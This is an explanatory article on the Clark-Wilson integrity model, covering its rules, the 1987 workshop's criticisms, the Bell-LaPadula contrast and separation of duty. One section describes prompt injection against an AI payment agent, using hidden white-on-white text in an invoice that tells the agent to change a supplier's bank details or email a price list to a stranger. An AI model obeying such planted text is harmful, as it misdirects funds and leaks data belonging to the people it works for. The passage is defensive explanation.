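# The Clark-Wilson integrity model and its critique of military computer security

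## Background: secrecy, integrity and access control

The Clark-Wilson model is a set of nine rules for keeping the records in a computer system correct. David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, proposed it in 1987 in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* (Katzke and Ruthberg, 1989) reprints the paper with the findings of a workshop that met to test it. The model came out of a disagreement about what computer security is for.

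A manufacturing company wants to keep its invoices from competitors, but it worries most about a payment clerk making a wrong entry, such as paying a firm that never delivered anything or sending the right payment to the wrong bank account. The company can lose money this way without anyone learning a secret. Mistakes in an intelligence analyst's reports can also do harm, but the analyst's agency built its rules around preventing disclosure, such as a foreign government learning the name of an informant. Such a disclosure does harm even if the file remains accurate.

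Confidentiality, or secrecy, means that information reaches only those entitled to it. Integrity, in Clark and Wilson's sense, means that data change only in authorised ways that keep them correct and in agreement with the world. Most organisations need some of each. Sandhu's *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* gives a commercial and a military example. In a payroll system, confidentiality keeps an employee from finding out the boss's salary, and integrity keeps the same employee from raising his or her own. In a military system, the enemy must neither learn nor alter a missile's target coordinates. Commercial and military users therefore differ in which loss they put first, and the disagreement is over how much that difference matters.

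### Policies, mechanisms and who decides

A security policy states what a system must protect and against which threats. Mechanisms, such as password checks, encryption routines and locked cabinets, provide the protection. In *Security Policies*, Anderson, Stajano and Lee put policy at the top of a design and mechanisms at the bottom, and they complain that many organisations write empty policies. Their mock example restricts data to people with a "need-to-know" but doesn't specify who determines that need or how.

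The distinction between policy and mechanism matters for Clark and Wilson because the same mechanism can serve opposite aims. People can therefore agree that a bank and an army have different security policies and still disagree about whether they need different mechanisms to enforce them.

Access control determines what a given program may do to a given piece of data. Under discretionary control, the person responsible for a file decides who may read or change it. Most everyday operating systems work this way. Under mandatory control, the system enforces a rule that neither users nor the owners of data can turn off.

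Sandhu uses an example with three users to show why discretionary controls alone cannot keep information secret. Tom owns a confidential file and gives Dick permission to read it, but not Harry. Dick copies the contents into a new file, which he owns, so he can let Harry read it. Harry can then see the contents even though the system enforced every permission Tom set. Discretionary controls restrict who can access a file, but not where its contents go once someone has read it.

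The word "mandatory" has caused some trouble. In military usage it came to mean one particular mechanism, in which the system compares the secrecy label on data with a person's clearance. Clark and Wilson used it for any control that is a necessary part of the system's operation and not up to the data's owner, and the workshop's participants agreed to do the same. In this broader sense, a mandatory control need not have anything to do with secrecy.

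### The Bell-LaPadula rules

The military mechanism grew out of timesharing, in which many people use one large computer at once. According to Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction*, some sites bought separate machines for highly classified work, despite the cost, because they would not risk a leak. Bell and LaPadula's *Secure Computer Systems* (1973) described a computer mathematically, giving "security" and "compromise" precise meanings. A later form of their model became the standard account of how one machine could hold secrets at several classification levels.

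Every piece of data carries a label, and so does every running program, which acts on behalf of some user and can never have a higher label than that user's clearance. A label has two parts. One is a level, such as Unclassified, Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. The other is a set of categories, which mark particular projects or sources. Label *a* dominates label *b* when

level(*a*) ≥ level(*b*) and categories(*a*) ⊇ categories(*b*).

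In an example from Anderson and colleagues, an official with a Top Secret clearance and no categories may not read a document marked Secret with the category Crypto. The official's level is high enough, but the category is missing. Labels ordered in this way form a lattice, in which any two labels have a lowest label that dominates both. A document that combines material from the two gets that label. Access control of this kind is therefore called the "lattice model".

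Two rules then govern every operation:

- No read up: a program may read data only if the program's label dominates the data's label.
- No write down: a program may write data only if the data's label dominates the program's label.

Both are "only if" rules. They apply in addition to any discretionary permissions, so a program that satisfies them may still lack the owner's permission. The argument for them has the form of a proof by induction. If the system starts in a secure state, and every permitted step from a secure state leads to another secure state, then no sequence of permitted steps can end in an insecure one.

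The first rule is easy to justify, but the second has the odd consequence that an unclassified program may write to a secret file it cannot read. Sandhu notes that lower-level programs can therefore damage secret data, accidentally or deliberately, and that some systems tighten the rule so that a program may write only at its own level. The original rule restricts where information goes but does not protect its accuracy.

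### Why secrecy needs a control on writing

Controlling who reads a classified document isn't enough to keep it secret, because someone authorized to read it can produce a new document with the wrong label. Clark and Wilson illustrate this with an example from the age of paper. Someone with access to a classified document photocopies it, cuts the classification markings off the copy with scissors, and photocopies the result. The final sheet has no markings and looks like any other piece of paper, so its owner can carry it past the guards.

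A computer user can leak information without being disloyal or even aware of it. A Trojan horse is a program that does something useful while also doing something its user would not have chosen. Suppose Dick would never betray Tom, but uses a text editor that Harry wrote. The editor works as expected, but it also copies whatever Dick opens into a new file and gives Harry permission to read it. Because the editor runs with Dick's authority, checks on read access don't stop it.

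Suppose the two rules apply, Tom and Dick have Secret clearances, Harry has none, and Tom's file is labeled Secret. If Dick runs the editor at the Secret level, it can read Tom's file, but it can only write files labeled Secret or above, which Harry cannot read. If Dick runs it at the unclassified level, it can write files for Harry but cannot read Tom's. The editor therefore cannot copy Tom's file to Harry at any level. Without the rule on writing, it could do so when run at the Secret level.

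The rule restricts programs rather than the people who use them. A person with a Secret clearance can still write an unclassified memo by logging in at the unclassified level, because the agency has already decided to trust that person to keep secrets out of it. The agency has not decided to trust the text editor, which might contain hidden functions, and checking every program for them is hardly practical.

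Sandhu acknowledges two gaps in the rules. They only stop flows between levels, so the editor's trick would still work if Harry also held a Secret clearance. A program can also signal without writing to any file. For example, a program running at the Secret level might claim and release a large amount of memory in a pattern that an unclassified program detects by requesting memory itself. Sandhu says such covert channels can carry up to several million bits per second where nobody has limited them.

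### What the Orange Book rated

In 1983 the US Department of Defense turned these ideas into a rating scheme, the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book after the colour of its cover. The edition that the Department of Defense (1985) issued as a formal standard set requirements for manufacturers and gave buyers a way to judge products. Evaluators from the National Computer Security Center examined a product's design documents and source code, tested it against each requirement and published a rating. The rating applied only to the product, so an agency that wanted to run classified work on it still had to approve its own installation.

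The criteria covered security features and also assurance, meaning the grounds for believing that the features work. Much of the assurance concerned the trusted computing base, the hardware and software that must work correctly for any security rule to hold. There were four divisions, with D at the bottom:

| Division | What a product needed |
|---|---|
| D, minimal protection | Nothing further: evaluators put a product here if it failed to meet a higher class |
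| C, discretionary protection | Controls that let users decide who may have access to their data; in the upper class, C2, also individual logins and an audit trail |
| B, mandatory protection | Secrecy labels on data, and rules based on those labels that users cannot override; the higher classes add a formal model of the policy, a search for covert channels and a trusted computing base small enough to analyse |
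| A, verified protection | The same functions as the top class of B, with formal verification of the design |

To move from C to B, a product had to enforce secrecy labels. A product with excellent controls of another kind stayed in C, where several widely used commercial security packages had been placed. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) later listed this among the scheme's faults, noting that evaluation gave no credit for capabilities outside the specific requirements and that the emphasis on disclosure seemed excessive to many commercial users.

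The Orange Book does address integrity, but only narrowly. Its glossary defines data integrity as the state in which the data in the computer matches the source documents and has not been exposed to alteration or destruction. If a clerk accurately enters a forged invoice, the data meets this definition, even though the company loses money when it pays the invoice.

### The thesis of 1987

Clark and Wilson argue that commercial data processing has its own security policies, which concern data integrity and often take priority over control of disclosure. They also argue that enforcing those policies requires some mechanisms that are separate from those in the Orange Book.

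Clark and Wilson used the word "military" to indicate where the secrecy policy came from, and after the workshop they repeated that the military and commercial sectors both need secrecy and integrity. They also conceded that it would be convenient if they were wrong about the two sectors needing different mechanisms, since the sectors could then share the cost of developing a single set. The idea of a common set had serious support at the time. In *Computer Security Policy Issues*, a talk given that same November, Ware (1987) described how the threats to government and commercial systems differed and still concluded that uniform, standardised safeguards would be essential.

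### AI agents and an old question

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools that read or change things outside it. A tool call is the agent's request for a program to carry out an operation, such as making a payment or deleting a file. The US standards institute NIST, whose predecessor co-sponsored the 1987 workshop, now has a programme for such systems. Its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* describes them as "capable of autonomous actions". Security Boulevard's *Beyond the Chatbot* (2026), a commentary on NIST's request for advice about securing agents, argues that once an agent can move money or adjust industrial controls, the main risk shifts from bad text to unauthorised execution.

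One threat it names is a form of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in material an agent reads to make the agent follow the attacker's instructions. Suppose an agent does the payment clerk's job, and one of the invoices contains an instruction, in white type on a white background, to replace the supplier's bank details. If the agent obeys, the attacker has used someone else's authority, roughly as Harry did with the text editor. Harry had to get Dick to run a program, whereas this attack only requires the agent to read the invoice.

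The hidden line could instead tell the agent to email the company's price list to a stranger. An agent that reads untrusted text and has real permissions is exposed to both the analyst's kind of loss and the clerk's. Whoever sets its limits has to decide whether to start with what it may read and reveal, as Bell and LaPadula did, or with what it may change, as Clark and Wilson did.

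## Well-formed transactions

Clark and Wilson based their model on the way clerks kept accounts before there were computers. Bookkeepers wrote in ink and corrected a mistake by adding a new entry, leaving the wrong one in place. The books therefore recorded every change, and an erasure was a sign of fraud. Bookkeepers also used double entry, in which each change to the books has two parts that account for each other. Writing a cheque, for example, requires an entry in the cash account and a matching one in accounts payable, which shows what the firm owes its suppliers. Someone else can later find any mismatch by balancing the books.

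A well-formed transaction changes data from one valid state to another. Even someone with authority to change a record should be able to change it only in ways that keep it correct. Double-entry bookkeeping is the most formal example Clark and Wilson give, but the idea applies beyond accounting.

Take a small firm with $10,000 in cash and no other assets. It owes its suppliers $4,000, and the remaining $6,000 is equity, the owners' share. The books balance when cash equals accounts payable plus equity:

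$10,000 = $4,000 + $6,000.

The firm then pays a supplier's invoice for $1,200. It has less cash, but it also owes less, so the clerk reduces both accounts:

$8,800 = $2,800 + $6,000.

If the clerk had reduced only the cash account, there would be $8,800 on one side and $10,000 on the other.

### The rules for changing data

Clark and Wilson use four terms to apply this to computers. A constrained data item (CDI) is any data whose integrity the model protects, here the balances of cash, accounts payable and equity. An unconstrained data item (UDI) is any other data, such as the amount that a clerk types or that an AI agent puts in a tool call. A transformation procedure (TP) is a certified program, such as the firm's "pay invoice", and only TPs may change CDIs. An integrity verification procedure (IVP) checks that all the CDIs are valid at the time it runs. The firm's IVP adds up the two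 sides of the equation.

Five of the model's nine rules concern well-formed transactions. Rules labeled C are certification rules, which depend on people judging that a program is correct, and rules labeled E are enforcement rules, which the computer applies by itself.

- C1: An IVP must establish that every CDI is in a valid state when the IVP runs.
- C2: People must certify that each TP is valid, meaning that if the CDIs are in a valid state when it starts, they are in a valid state when it ends. For each TP they must also list the sets of CDIs for which the certification holds, in the form (TP, (CDI*a*, CDI*b*, CDI*c*, …)).
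- E1: The system must keep that list. It must ensure that nothing but a TP manipulates a CDI, and that the TP does so only as some entry in the list allows.
- C4: People must certify that each TP writes to a log everything necessary to reconstruct the nature of the operation. The log is itself a CDI, and TPs can only add to it.
- C5: If a TP takes a UDI as input, people must certify that for every possible value of the UDI it performs either a valid transformation or none. It turns the input into a CDI or rejects it.

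The one-sided entry shows what C1 is for. The IVP compares $8,800 with $10,000 and reports a difference of $1,200. It doesn't identify the program that caused the difference, and it can't detect the error until someone runs it.

Under C2, someone has to check that "pay invoice" cannot produce such an entry. For this ledger the check takes one line of algebra. If cash = payable + equity before the payment, and the program subtracts the same amount *x* from cash and from accounts payable, then

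cash − *x* = (payable − *x*) + equity,

so the books still balance. The certifier then adds the entry (pay invoice, (cash, accounts payable)) to the list.

E1 stops a mistake that the IVP would not detect. Suppose a programming error makes "pay invoice" take the $1,200 out of equity instead of accounts payable. The books would still balance ($8,800 = $4,000 + $4,800), but the firm would appear to owe money it had already paid. The system refuses the change because equity isn't among the accounts listed for the program.

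### Input from outside

A clerk might type 12OO, with two letter Os, instead of 1200. A badly written program might read the 12, subtract $12 from the cash balance, and then fail on the letters before updating accounts payable. Rule C5 prohibits such a program. "Pay invoice" must reject the input and leave the ledger at $10,000 = $4,000 + $6,000.

An input of −1200 is harder to handle because it is a proper number. Subtracting it from both accounts gives $11,200 = $5,200 + $6,000. The books balance, but they show cash that the firm doesn't have. So besides checking the equation, the certifier must decide which inputs make sense for this program.

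Ruthberg and Polk (1989), in *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Data Integrity*, the record of a second meeting held that January, summarise a paper by Robert Jueneman that describes an "integrity domain". This is the set of inputs a process may accept, together with the rules of form and meaning by which it accepts or rejects them. Jueneman concluded that a process has integrity only relative to such a domain, and even then only with some probability. Rule C5 demands more because it covers every possible input value. This is achievable for a field that holds a sum of money but much harder for one that holds a page of text.

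IBM's Advanced Administrative System, begun in 1966, had been working in roughly this way for two decades. William Murray of Ernst & Whinney describes it in a paper that Katzke and Ruthberg reprint. Tens of thousands of people used it to process hundreds of thousands of business transactions a day. Its programs check every field of an entry and process nothing until every field passes. If a user types a customer number, the program displays that customer's name and address and asks the user to confirm that this is the right customer. At the end it shows a summary of what the transaction will do, and changes the database only after the user confirms.

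Another argument for catching errors at the keyboard is economic. Murray cites a National Bureau of Standards estimate that correcting a wrong keystroke costs ten cents if someone notices it immediately and may cost two dollars once it has reached the database. If the firm has shipped goods based on the error, the cost is far higher.

### The log

The log required by C4 keeps a permanent record of transactions, as ink did on paper. For the $1,200 payment, it might hold the clerk's name, the program, the invoice number, the amount and the time. Clark and Wilson treat the log as another CDI, with a program that can only append to it, so they add no special enforcement rule to protect it. The entry for "pay invoice" becomes (pay invoice, (cash, accounts payable, log)).

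People at the October 1987 workshop disagreed about what the log was for. Donn Parker and Peter Neumann, who summarized the meeting, read C4 as calling for evidence for auditors, not a means of restoring a system after a crash. The group that studied auditing also wanted to use the log for recovery, billing, and watching for attacks. The group that studied the size and functions of TPs doubted that "append-only" was the only safe design and worried that the wording might discourage people from reading the log.

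That last group also warned against relying too heavily on a log that the TP itself keeps, which seems the most serious of the complaints. If a faulty "pay invoice" takes $1,200 from cash and records a payment of $120, the log is wrong for the same reason that the ledger is. IBM's system kept three records. The transaction program wrote one, the security software recorded who started and finished each transaction, and the database software recorded every change to the data. A shared sequence number linked the last two, so an auditor could trace a change without trusting the program that made it.

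### Atomic transactions and input checks

Database programmers also use the word "transaction", and they call one atomic if either all of its changes take effect or none do. Suppose the power fails after "pay invoice" has reduced cash but before it has reduced accounts payable. A database that guarantees atomicity will restore cash to $10,000 when it restarts. But a badly written program that reduces cash and does nothing else can also run atomically, in which case the database keeps the incorrect change.

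A well-formed transaction therefore needs more than atomicity. Parker and Neumann came close to equating the two when they described well-formed transactions as balanced entries that a program must complete entirely or not at all. The workshop's group on assurance instead complained that the model left atomicity out. The group pointed out that adding it requires mechanisms such as locks and message queues, which are further TPs and CDIs that the ledger depends on and that someone must also certify.

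Database software nonetheless seems well suited to these rules. In a second-workshop paper that Ruthberg and Polk summarise, Rae Burns argued that database systems already have ways to express CDIs, TPs and IVPs, whereas operating systems and communication systems do not provide them directly. The participants who examined databases agreed that existing features were adequate, though they wanted better ones.

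Checking input also doesn't ensure that a program updates the ledger correctly. A program may confirm that an amount is a positive number and that the invoice exists, then post the payment to one account instead of two. C5 covers the step from outside data to protected data, while C2 covers what the program then does to the ledger. C2 also applies to programs that take no outside input, such as one that adds interest at the end of each month.

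### The proof by induction

Clark and Wilson argue that a system which follows these rules stays valid however long it runs. Their argument has the same form as the one for the Bell-LaPadula rules, with "valid" in place of "secure". Let *V* be the set of valid states, and let *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on be the states of the CDIs after no changes, one change, two changes and so on. The argument needs four premises:

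1. An IVP has confirmed that *s*₀ is in *V*.
2. A TP that starts from a state in *V* always ends in a state in *V*.
3. Only TPs change CDIs.
4. TPs run one at a time, or with the same result as if they did.

Each state after the first then results from one complete run of one TP on the previous state. If *sₖ* is in *V*, so is *sₖ*₊₁. Since *s*₀ is in *V*, every later state is too. C1 is meant to ensure that the first state is valid, C2 and C5 that TPs keep it valid, and E1 that only TPs change the data. The 1987 paper mentions the requirement that TPs run one at a time only in a footnote, and leaves it to database software.

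Without a check on the opening state, a correct program can leave an existing error in place. If an old mistake has left equity at $5,500, for example, the books show $10,000 against $9,500. "Pay invoice" correctly subtracts $1,200 from each side, leaving $8,800 against $8,300. The $500 error remains, and further correct payments won't remove it.

If one faulty transformation procedure (TP) posts a debit without a matching credit, every later TP starts from an invalid state. Certification rule C2 gives no assurance about the result, because it requires a TP to produce a valid state only when it starts from one.

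Even if every program is correct and the initial state is valid, the argument fails if anything other than a TP can change the data. A clerk with a text editor could change cash from $10,000 to $9,000 without changing anything else. A rule like E1 prevents this only if the operating system enforces it reliably. Workshop participants were more worried about "superzapping", the use of a maintenance tool to alter stored data directly, bypassing the controls above it. They concluded that TPs would not work without a trusted computing base underneath them.

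Two correct programs can also produce an incorrect result if they run at the same time. For example, two clerks might pay invoices of $1,200 and $800 at the same moment. If the payments were processed one after the other, the books would balance at $8,000 = $2,000 + $6,000. But the program making the $800 payment might read the cash balance before the other program changes it, and read accounts payable afterwards. It would then write cash as $9,200 and accounts payable as $2,000, leaving the books out of balance by $1,200.

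A worse error occurs if the program making the $800 payment reads both balances too early and writes $9,200 and $3,200. The IVP detects no error, because $9,200 = $3,200 + $6,000, but $2,000 has left the firm and the ledger shows only $800 of it. Young's *The Clark-Wilson Model* describes a check that would catch this, using the example of a bank, where the funds at the start of the day, plus deposits, minus withdrawals, should equal the funds at the end. For the firm, $10,000 minus the $2,000 of payments in the log should leave $8,000, but the ledger shows $9,200. This check needs a log because it tests what happened between two moments, while the equation tests the books at only one.

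### Doubts about the proof

The assurance group, which included Clark, was satisfied that existing systems could enforce the E rules, but it had doubts about the induction. It asked whether a group of well-formed transactions is itself well formed. According to Parker and Neumann, many of the experts present thought this was the most difficult step in building an assured system.

The proof is logically sound if "valid" means the same thing throughout, but the group suspected that it didn't. Someone who certifies a TP looks at the CDIs that the program uses, while the proof's conclusion is about all the CDIs taken together.

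Suppose the firm also keeps a file of unpaid invoices, which should add up to the balance of accounts payable. "Pay invoice" was written before the file existed and doesn't update it. After the $1,200 payment, the ledger balances at $8,800 = $2,800 + $6,000, but the file still lists $4,000 of unpaid invoices. A clerk who relies on the file may pay the same invoice again, and the ledger will still balance, at $7,600 = $1,600 + $6,000.

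The firm can fix this by adding agreement with the file to its definition of "valid" and rewriting "pay invoice" to update the file. But then it has to recertify every TP that touches accounts payable or the file, and do something similar whenever it adds another condition. Keeping the definition simple doesn't solve the problem either. The assurance group observed that if balanced books were the only condition, users could corrupt the accounts in any way that kept the two sides equal. The group challenged Clark and Wilson to produce a large set of useful conditions that hold for the whole system whenever each transaction preserves them locally.

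The group also worried about circularity. For example, the file of users and passwords is a CDI, and the TP that maintains it works correctly only if the file is already correct. The group called such circularity fatal to the induction, which seems too strong. A proof can assume that the file and the program's access to it are both sound at one step, and show that they are still sound at the next. But the circularity does make verification harder in practice, because an engineer has to examine the two together.

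Parker and Neumann report that the group's "most severe doubt" was whether anyone could draw a clear boundary around the system, and whether the induction was sound for "any but toy systems". Someone in the audience replied that a Boeing 747 flies without formal verification. Someone answered that its builders had gone through very similar steps. They added that an aircraft built as sloppily as IBM's operating system OS/360 would not fly, and somebody pointed out that OS/360 did not have to fly.

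Experience with real systems supports both sides of this. Honeywell was building a secure computer called LOCK around structures much like Clark and Wilson's, and even very simple applications on it produced large numbers of TPs and CDIs. But Murray says that IBM's administrative system, a substantial one, implemented all nine rules, and his account is good evidence that a big organisation can work under them. It is weaker evidence for the induction, because although each program's developer, owner and maintainer certified that it met IBM's programming standards, nobody had proved that all the programs together kept the data valid.

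The assurance group asked for such a proof, even for a trivial system, in a form that an automated theorem prover could check. As part of their response, Clark and Wilson accepted that "framework" might be a better word than "model", since some people expected a model to be more complete than theirs was. Ruthberg and Polk record that the people who examined integrity models at the second workshop, fifteen months later, had still not found a completely satisfactory one.

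### Half-finished sequences and repairs

A purchase involves an order, a delivery, an invoice and a payment, which are separate transactions and may be weeks apart. Each can be well formed even if the purchase is incomplete. Parker and Neumann list the question of what a partly completed sequence means as one of the model's difficulties.

The difficulty arises when an auditor tries to balance a busy system. Suppose the firm's cash system posts payments at once and its payables system posts them overnight. An IVP run in the evening would show $8,800 against $10,000, just as it would after a one-sided entry. The workshop group that studied how records correspond to reality recommended treating such differences as suspense items, which are entries whose other half has not yet been posted. The auditor lists the items in suspense in one snapshot, then takes another later to see which have cleared.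 If accounts payable has fallen to $2,800 by morning, the item was merely late. If it stays at $4,000 in repeated snapshots, something is wrong.

The evening posting can satisfy C2 only if the definition of a valid state allows for the missing half of the entry. The firm could open a suspense account and record $8,800 + $1,200 in suspense = $4,000 + $6,000. The posting is then a well-formed transaction, and so is the overnight one that clears the account. But the equation would still hold if the $1,200 stayed in suspense for a year, so someone also has to set a time limit for clearing it.

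A firm may also require transactions to happen in a particular order, such as approval before payment. The model has no rule for this, but a programmer can store an invoice's status in a CDI and write the "pay invoice" transaction so that it checks the status first. Clark and Wilson disliked this solution because it puts the firm's policy inside a program instead of stating it as a rule that the system can enforce.

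C2 applies to programs that start from a valid state. If the data are already wrong, an ordinary TP will carry the error forward, as with the $500 missing from equity. The group on correspondence with reality concluded that the model might need special TPs to correct such errors.

A program that repairs an unbalanced ledger may have to make a one-sided entry itself. Suppose a one-sided entry has left the ledger at $8,800 against $4,000 + $6,000. One repair is to subtract $1,200 from accounts payable alone, but doing that to a balanced ledger would unbalance it. The program can satisfy C2 if it checks the books first and does nothing when they balance. Someone still has to look at the log or the bank statement to find out which side to change, because the equation doesn't show it. If the firm paid the supplier, accounts payable should fall to $2,800. If the clerk entered a payment that never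 happened, cash should go back up to $10,000. An error that leaves the books balanced, like the double payment, won't trigger the repair at all.

### The IVP as a second safeguard

The induction needs an IVP only once, to establish that the starting state is valid. It hardly needs one even then, because, as Clark and Wilson pointed out after the workshop, a firm could start with an empty system, which is valid since it contains no incorrect data, and use only certified TPs from then on. Several participants had wondered why IVPs were a separate category in the model, and one comment was that they are necessary only because Clark and Wilson didn't trust the rest of their method.

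In the comments that Katzke and Ruthberg print, Clark and Wilson agreed that this was true in practice. Accountants balance the books once a year even when good controls have been in force all year. The IVP is a periodic cross-check in case a certified program has a fault or someone has found a way around the system. It may not find the damage quickly, but anyone trying to corrupt the ledger undetected has to defeat the IVP as well as the ordinary controls, and knowing this may deter them. For the same reason, Clark and Wilson wanted the IVP to compare the records with the world as well as with one another.

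An independent check answers much of the criticism of the proof. A gap in the proof would be disastrous if the firm had no other reason to trust the ledger, but with the check it can tolerate some doubt about whether its TPs are perfect. The workshop's auditing group followed the same reasoning when it suggested that data become more questionable the longer it has been since the last IVP. It proposed stamping each CDI with the time of its last check and reporting overdue checks.

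The assurance group doubted that the check would be independent. It argued that an IVP for internal consistency would probably be a mirror image of the specification for the TP that produced the data, and that most errors in specifications are omissions. If the specification for "pay invoice" leaves out the file of unpaid invoices, a balancing program written from the same document will leave it out too, and both will accept a ledger that leads the firm to pay twice. Clark and Wilson's reply holds only if the two procedures don't contain the same mistakes, which depends largely on who writes and runs them. The auditing group thought an IVP might deserve more weight when an auditor runs it than when the firm's own staff do.

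## Separation of duty

Suppose a clerk at the small firm invents a supplier. The clerk orders $1,200 worth of goods from it, records that they have arrived, records a home-made invoice, and authorises payment to a bank account under the clerk's own control. The firm begins with the same ledger as before, $10,000 in cash against $4,000 owed and $6,000 of equity. It counts the goods in its storeroom as an asset, so recording the invoice adds $1,200 to each side:

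$10,000 cash + $1,200 stock = $5,200 + $6,000.

Paying the invoice then takes $1,200 off each side:

$8,800 cash + $1,200 stock = $4,000 + $6,000.

Every program has done what its certifiers said it would do, and the integrity verification procedure (IVP) that adds up the two sides finds nothing wrong, even though there are no goods in the storeroom.

Clark and Wilson use a fraud in which a firm pays a fictitious company to explain why well-formed transactions are not enough. The firm's records agree with one another (internal consistency) but not with the world (external consistency). A computer usually has no sensors in the storeroom, so it can't check external consistency directly.

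Under separation of duty, which accountants also call segregation of duty, a firm splits an operation so that no one person can complete it. This makes false records harder to create. An integrity verification procedure (IVP) could include a stock count, but the count would find a shortage only after the firm had paid for the missing goods.

### Four steps and three rules

Clark and Wilson divide a purchase into four steps:

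1. authorising the purchase order
2. recording the arrival of the goods
3. recording the arrival of the invoice
4. authorising payment.

A different person performs each of the four steps, and nobody should authorise payment until the other three are properly complete. A clerk can still order goods from an invented supplier, but a colleague in the storeroom will have no delivery to record. The records should therefore match what happened, unless some of the four people conspire.

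Three of the model's nine rules put this into a computer system:

- E2: The system must keep a list of entries of the form (user, TP, (CDI*a*, CDI*b*, CDI*c*, …)). Each entry names a user, a program and the data that the program may touch on that user's behalf. The system must allow only the executions that the list describes.
- C3: People must certify that the list in E2 meets the separation-of-duty requirement.
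- E3: The system must authenticate each user who tries to run a TP, for example by asking for a password.

An entry in the E2 list is called an access triple. Suppose the firm has three clerks, Alan, Beth and Carol, and a manager, Dave. A suitable list would be:

- (Alan, authorise order, (orders, log))
- (Beth, record delivery, (deliveries, log))
- (Carol, record invoice, (invoices, stock, accounts payable, log))
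- (Dave, pay invoice, (orders, deliveries, invoices, cash, accounts payable, log))

"Pay invoice" now reads more files than it did before, because it has to find a matching order, delivery and invoice before it pays.

These triples contain everything in the list that E1 requires, which names programs and data but not users. Clark and Wilson admit that this makes E1 formally unnecessary. They kept it partly to show that there are two problems to solve, internal consistency (E1) and external consistency (E2).

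Now suppose that Beth, Carol and Dave each take a holiday. Each time, someone gives Alan the absent colleague's program for the week and forgets to take it away again. By autumn the list includes:

- (Alan, authorise order, (orders, log))
- (Alan, record delivery, (deliveries, log))
- (Alan, record invoice, (invoices, stock, accounts payable, log))
- (Alan, pay invoice, (orders, deliveries, invoices, cash, accounts payable, log))

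The system enforces this list as strictly as the good one. If Alan invents a supplier, he can enter a matching order, delivery and invoice himself, and "pay invoice" will find that they match and pay. Each line might look reasonable to the person who added it, but the lines together allow fraud, so C3 requires someone to judge the list as a whole.

Murray, in the papers that Katzke and Ruthberg reprint, gives some standard tests for separation of duty. The person who originates a transaction should not also approve it. Someone who can add suppliers to the payables file should not approve invoices for payment, which would obstruct fraud through an invented supplier earlier in the process. A cashier should not keep the ledger, because the person who holds an asset should not also keep the records about it. A programmer should not run programs that he or she can change, which is close to Clark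 and Wilson's rule that whoever certifies a program may not execute it.

The tests are useful only if the programs are small enough. If one transformation procedure (TP) both records an invoice and pays it, a manager cannot use a list to assign those steps to different people. The workshop group on the size of TPs therefore recommended making them small enough that a manager never has to grant one privilege in order to grant another.

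Checking the list by eye also becomes impractical as it grows. An early audit of IBM's Advanced Administrative System found many users with combinations of permissions that broke good practice. IBM's developers responded with a table called the Conflict Matrix, in which the owner of each type of transaction lists the types that conflict with it. When a manager tries to give a user a new permission, the system compares it with the ones the user already has. The developers first meant the table only to advise managers, but later audits still found too many exceptions, so they made the system block conflicting permissions. If the firm's table listed "record delivery" and "pay invoice" as conflicting, nobody could have given Alan both without a special exception.

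### Collusion and random assignment

Four people handle each purchase, but two of them may be able to defeat the control by colluding. Alan orders goods from an invented supplier, and Beth records a delivery that never came. Carol records a forged invoice in good faith, and Dave pays it because it matches the order and the delivery record. Carol and Dave don't detect the fraud because they see only the documents, not the storeroom.

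Auditors certify a system as correct with the disclaimer that they assume employees have not colluded. Clark and Wilson acknowledge that this assumption might seem risky, but say, without giving figures, that separation of duty has proved very effective against fraud in practice. They also suggest choosing people for some steps at random, so that any planned collusion "is safe only by chance".

Suppose the firm grows until it has ten clerks, all able to authorise orders and record deliveries. For each purchase, the system picks two different clerks at random and gives them one step each. The number of possible pairs is

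(10 × 9) / 2 = 45,

and each is equally likely. Alan and Beth therefore get both steps of a given purchase with probability 1/45, or about 2%. When those steps were their fixed jobs, they got both every time.

The protection weakens quickly if more people are in on the fraud. With *k* conspirators among the ten clerks, the probability that both steps go to conspirators is

*k*(*k* − 1) / 90.

That is 1/15 for three conspirators and 2/9 for five.

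It also matters when the clerks learn who has which step. If the system announces both names at the start, Alan and Beth can behave honestly until it assigns the two of them to the same purchase. Over 45 purchases, the chance that this happens at least once is 1 − (44/45)⁴⁵, or about 64%. If the system picks the second clerk only when a delivery is due, Alan has to place the false order without knowing who will handle the delivery. The chance that Beth gets it is 1 in 9, and otherwise it goes to a clerk who has not agreed to lie. The workshop's group on correspondence with reality seems to have had this in mind when it proposed random assignments that would keep workers from knowing who else was handling a transaction.

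### Separation by role or by transaction

The small firm's first list gives each person a fixed job. This is static separation. It is safe but rigid, because nobody can record a delivery while Beth is ill. Random assignment needs a more flexible rule, under which every clerk has permission for both steps but must not perform both on the same purchase.

Nash and Poland, in *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty*, argued in 1990 that many offices already use a more flexible form of separation, in which what a person may do depends on what that person has already done. This is a form of dynamic separation. In their example, data entry clerks enter invoices, purchasing officers verify them and supervisors authorise payment. If invoices pile up, an officer with nothing else to do will enter some, and a supervisor may verify a complicated one. But an officer never verifies an invoice that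 he or she entered, and a supervisor never authorises payment on one that he or she verified. Nash and Poland's rule allows a user to run a transaction on a data item if the user has permission for that type of transaction on that item and has run no other transaction on it.

Sandhu (1988) had proposed a notation for such policies, the transaction control expression. It is a list of steps attached to a record, stating who may perform each one. Sandhu (1990), in *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems*, illustrates it with a voucher for a cheque:

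prepare • clerk; approve • supervisor; issue • clerk.

The steps must happen in this order, and a different person must perform each one. As they do so, the system replaces the roles with names:

| Step | At the start | After approval | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| prepare | clerk | Tom | Tom |
| approve | supervisor | Dick | Dick |
| issue | clerk | clerk | Harry |

If Tom prepares a voucher and Dick approves it, the system blocks Tom from issuing the cheque, even though Tom is a clerk. He can still issue cheques for vouchers that other people prepared.

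Sandhu's transaction control expression starts as a rule for who may perform each step of a transaction, and becomes a record of who performed them as the steps are completed. Sandhu took the idea from paper forms, which carry the signatures of everyone who has handled them. Computer systems typically keep a record's history separately, in an audit trail. The expression also lets the system enforce the order of the steps, which Clark and Wilson's rules leave to the programs.

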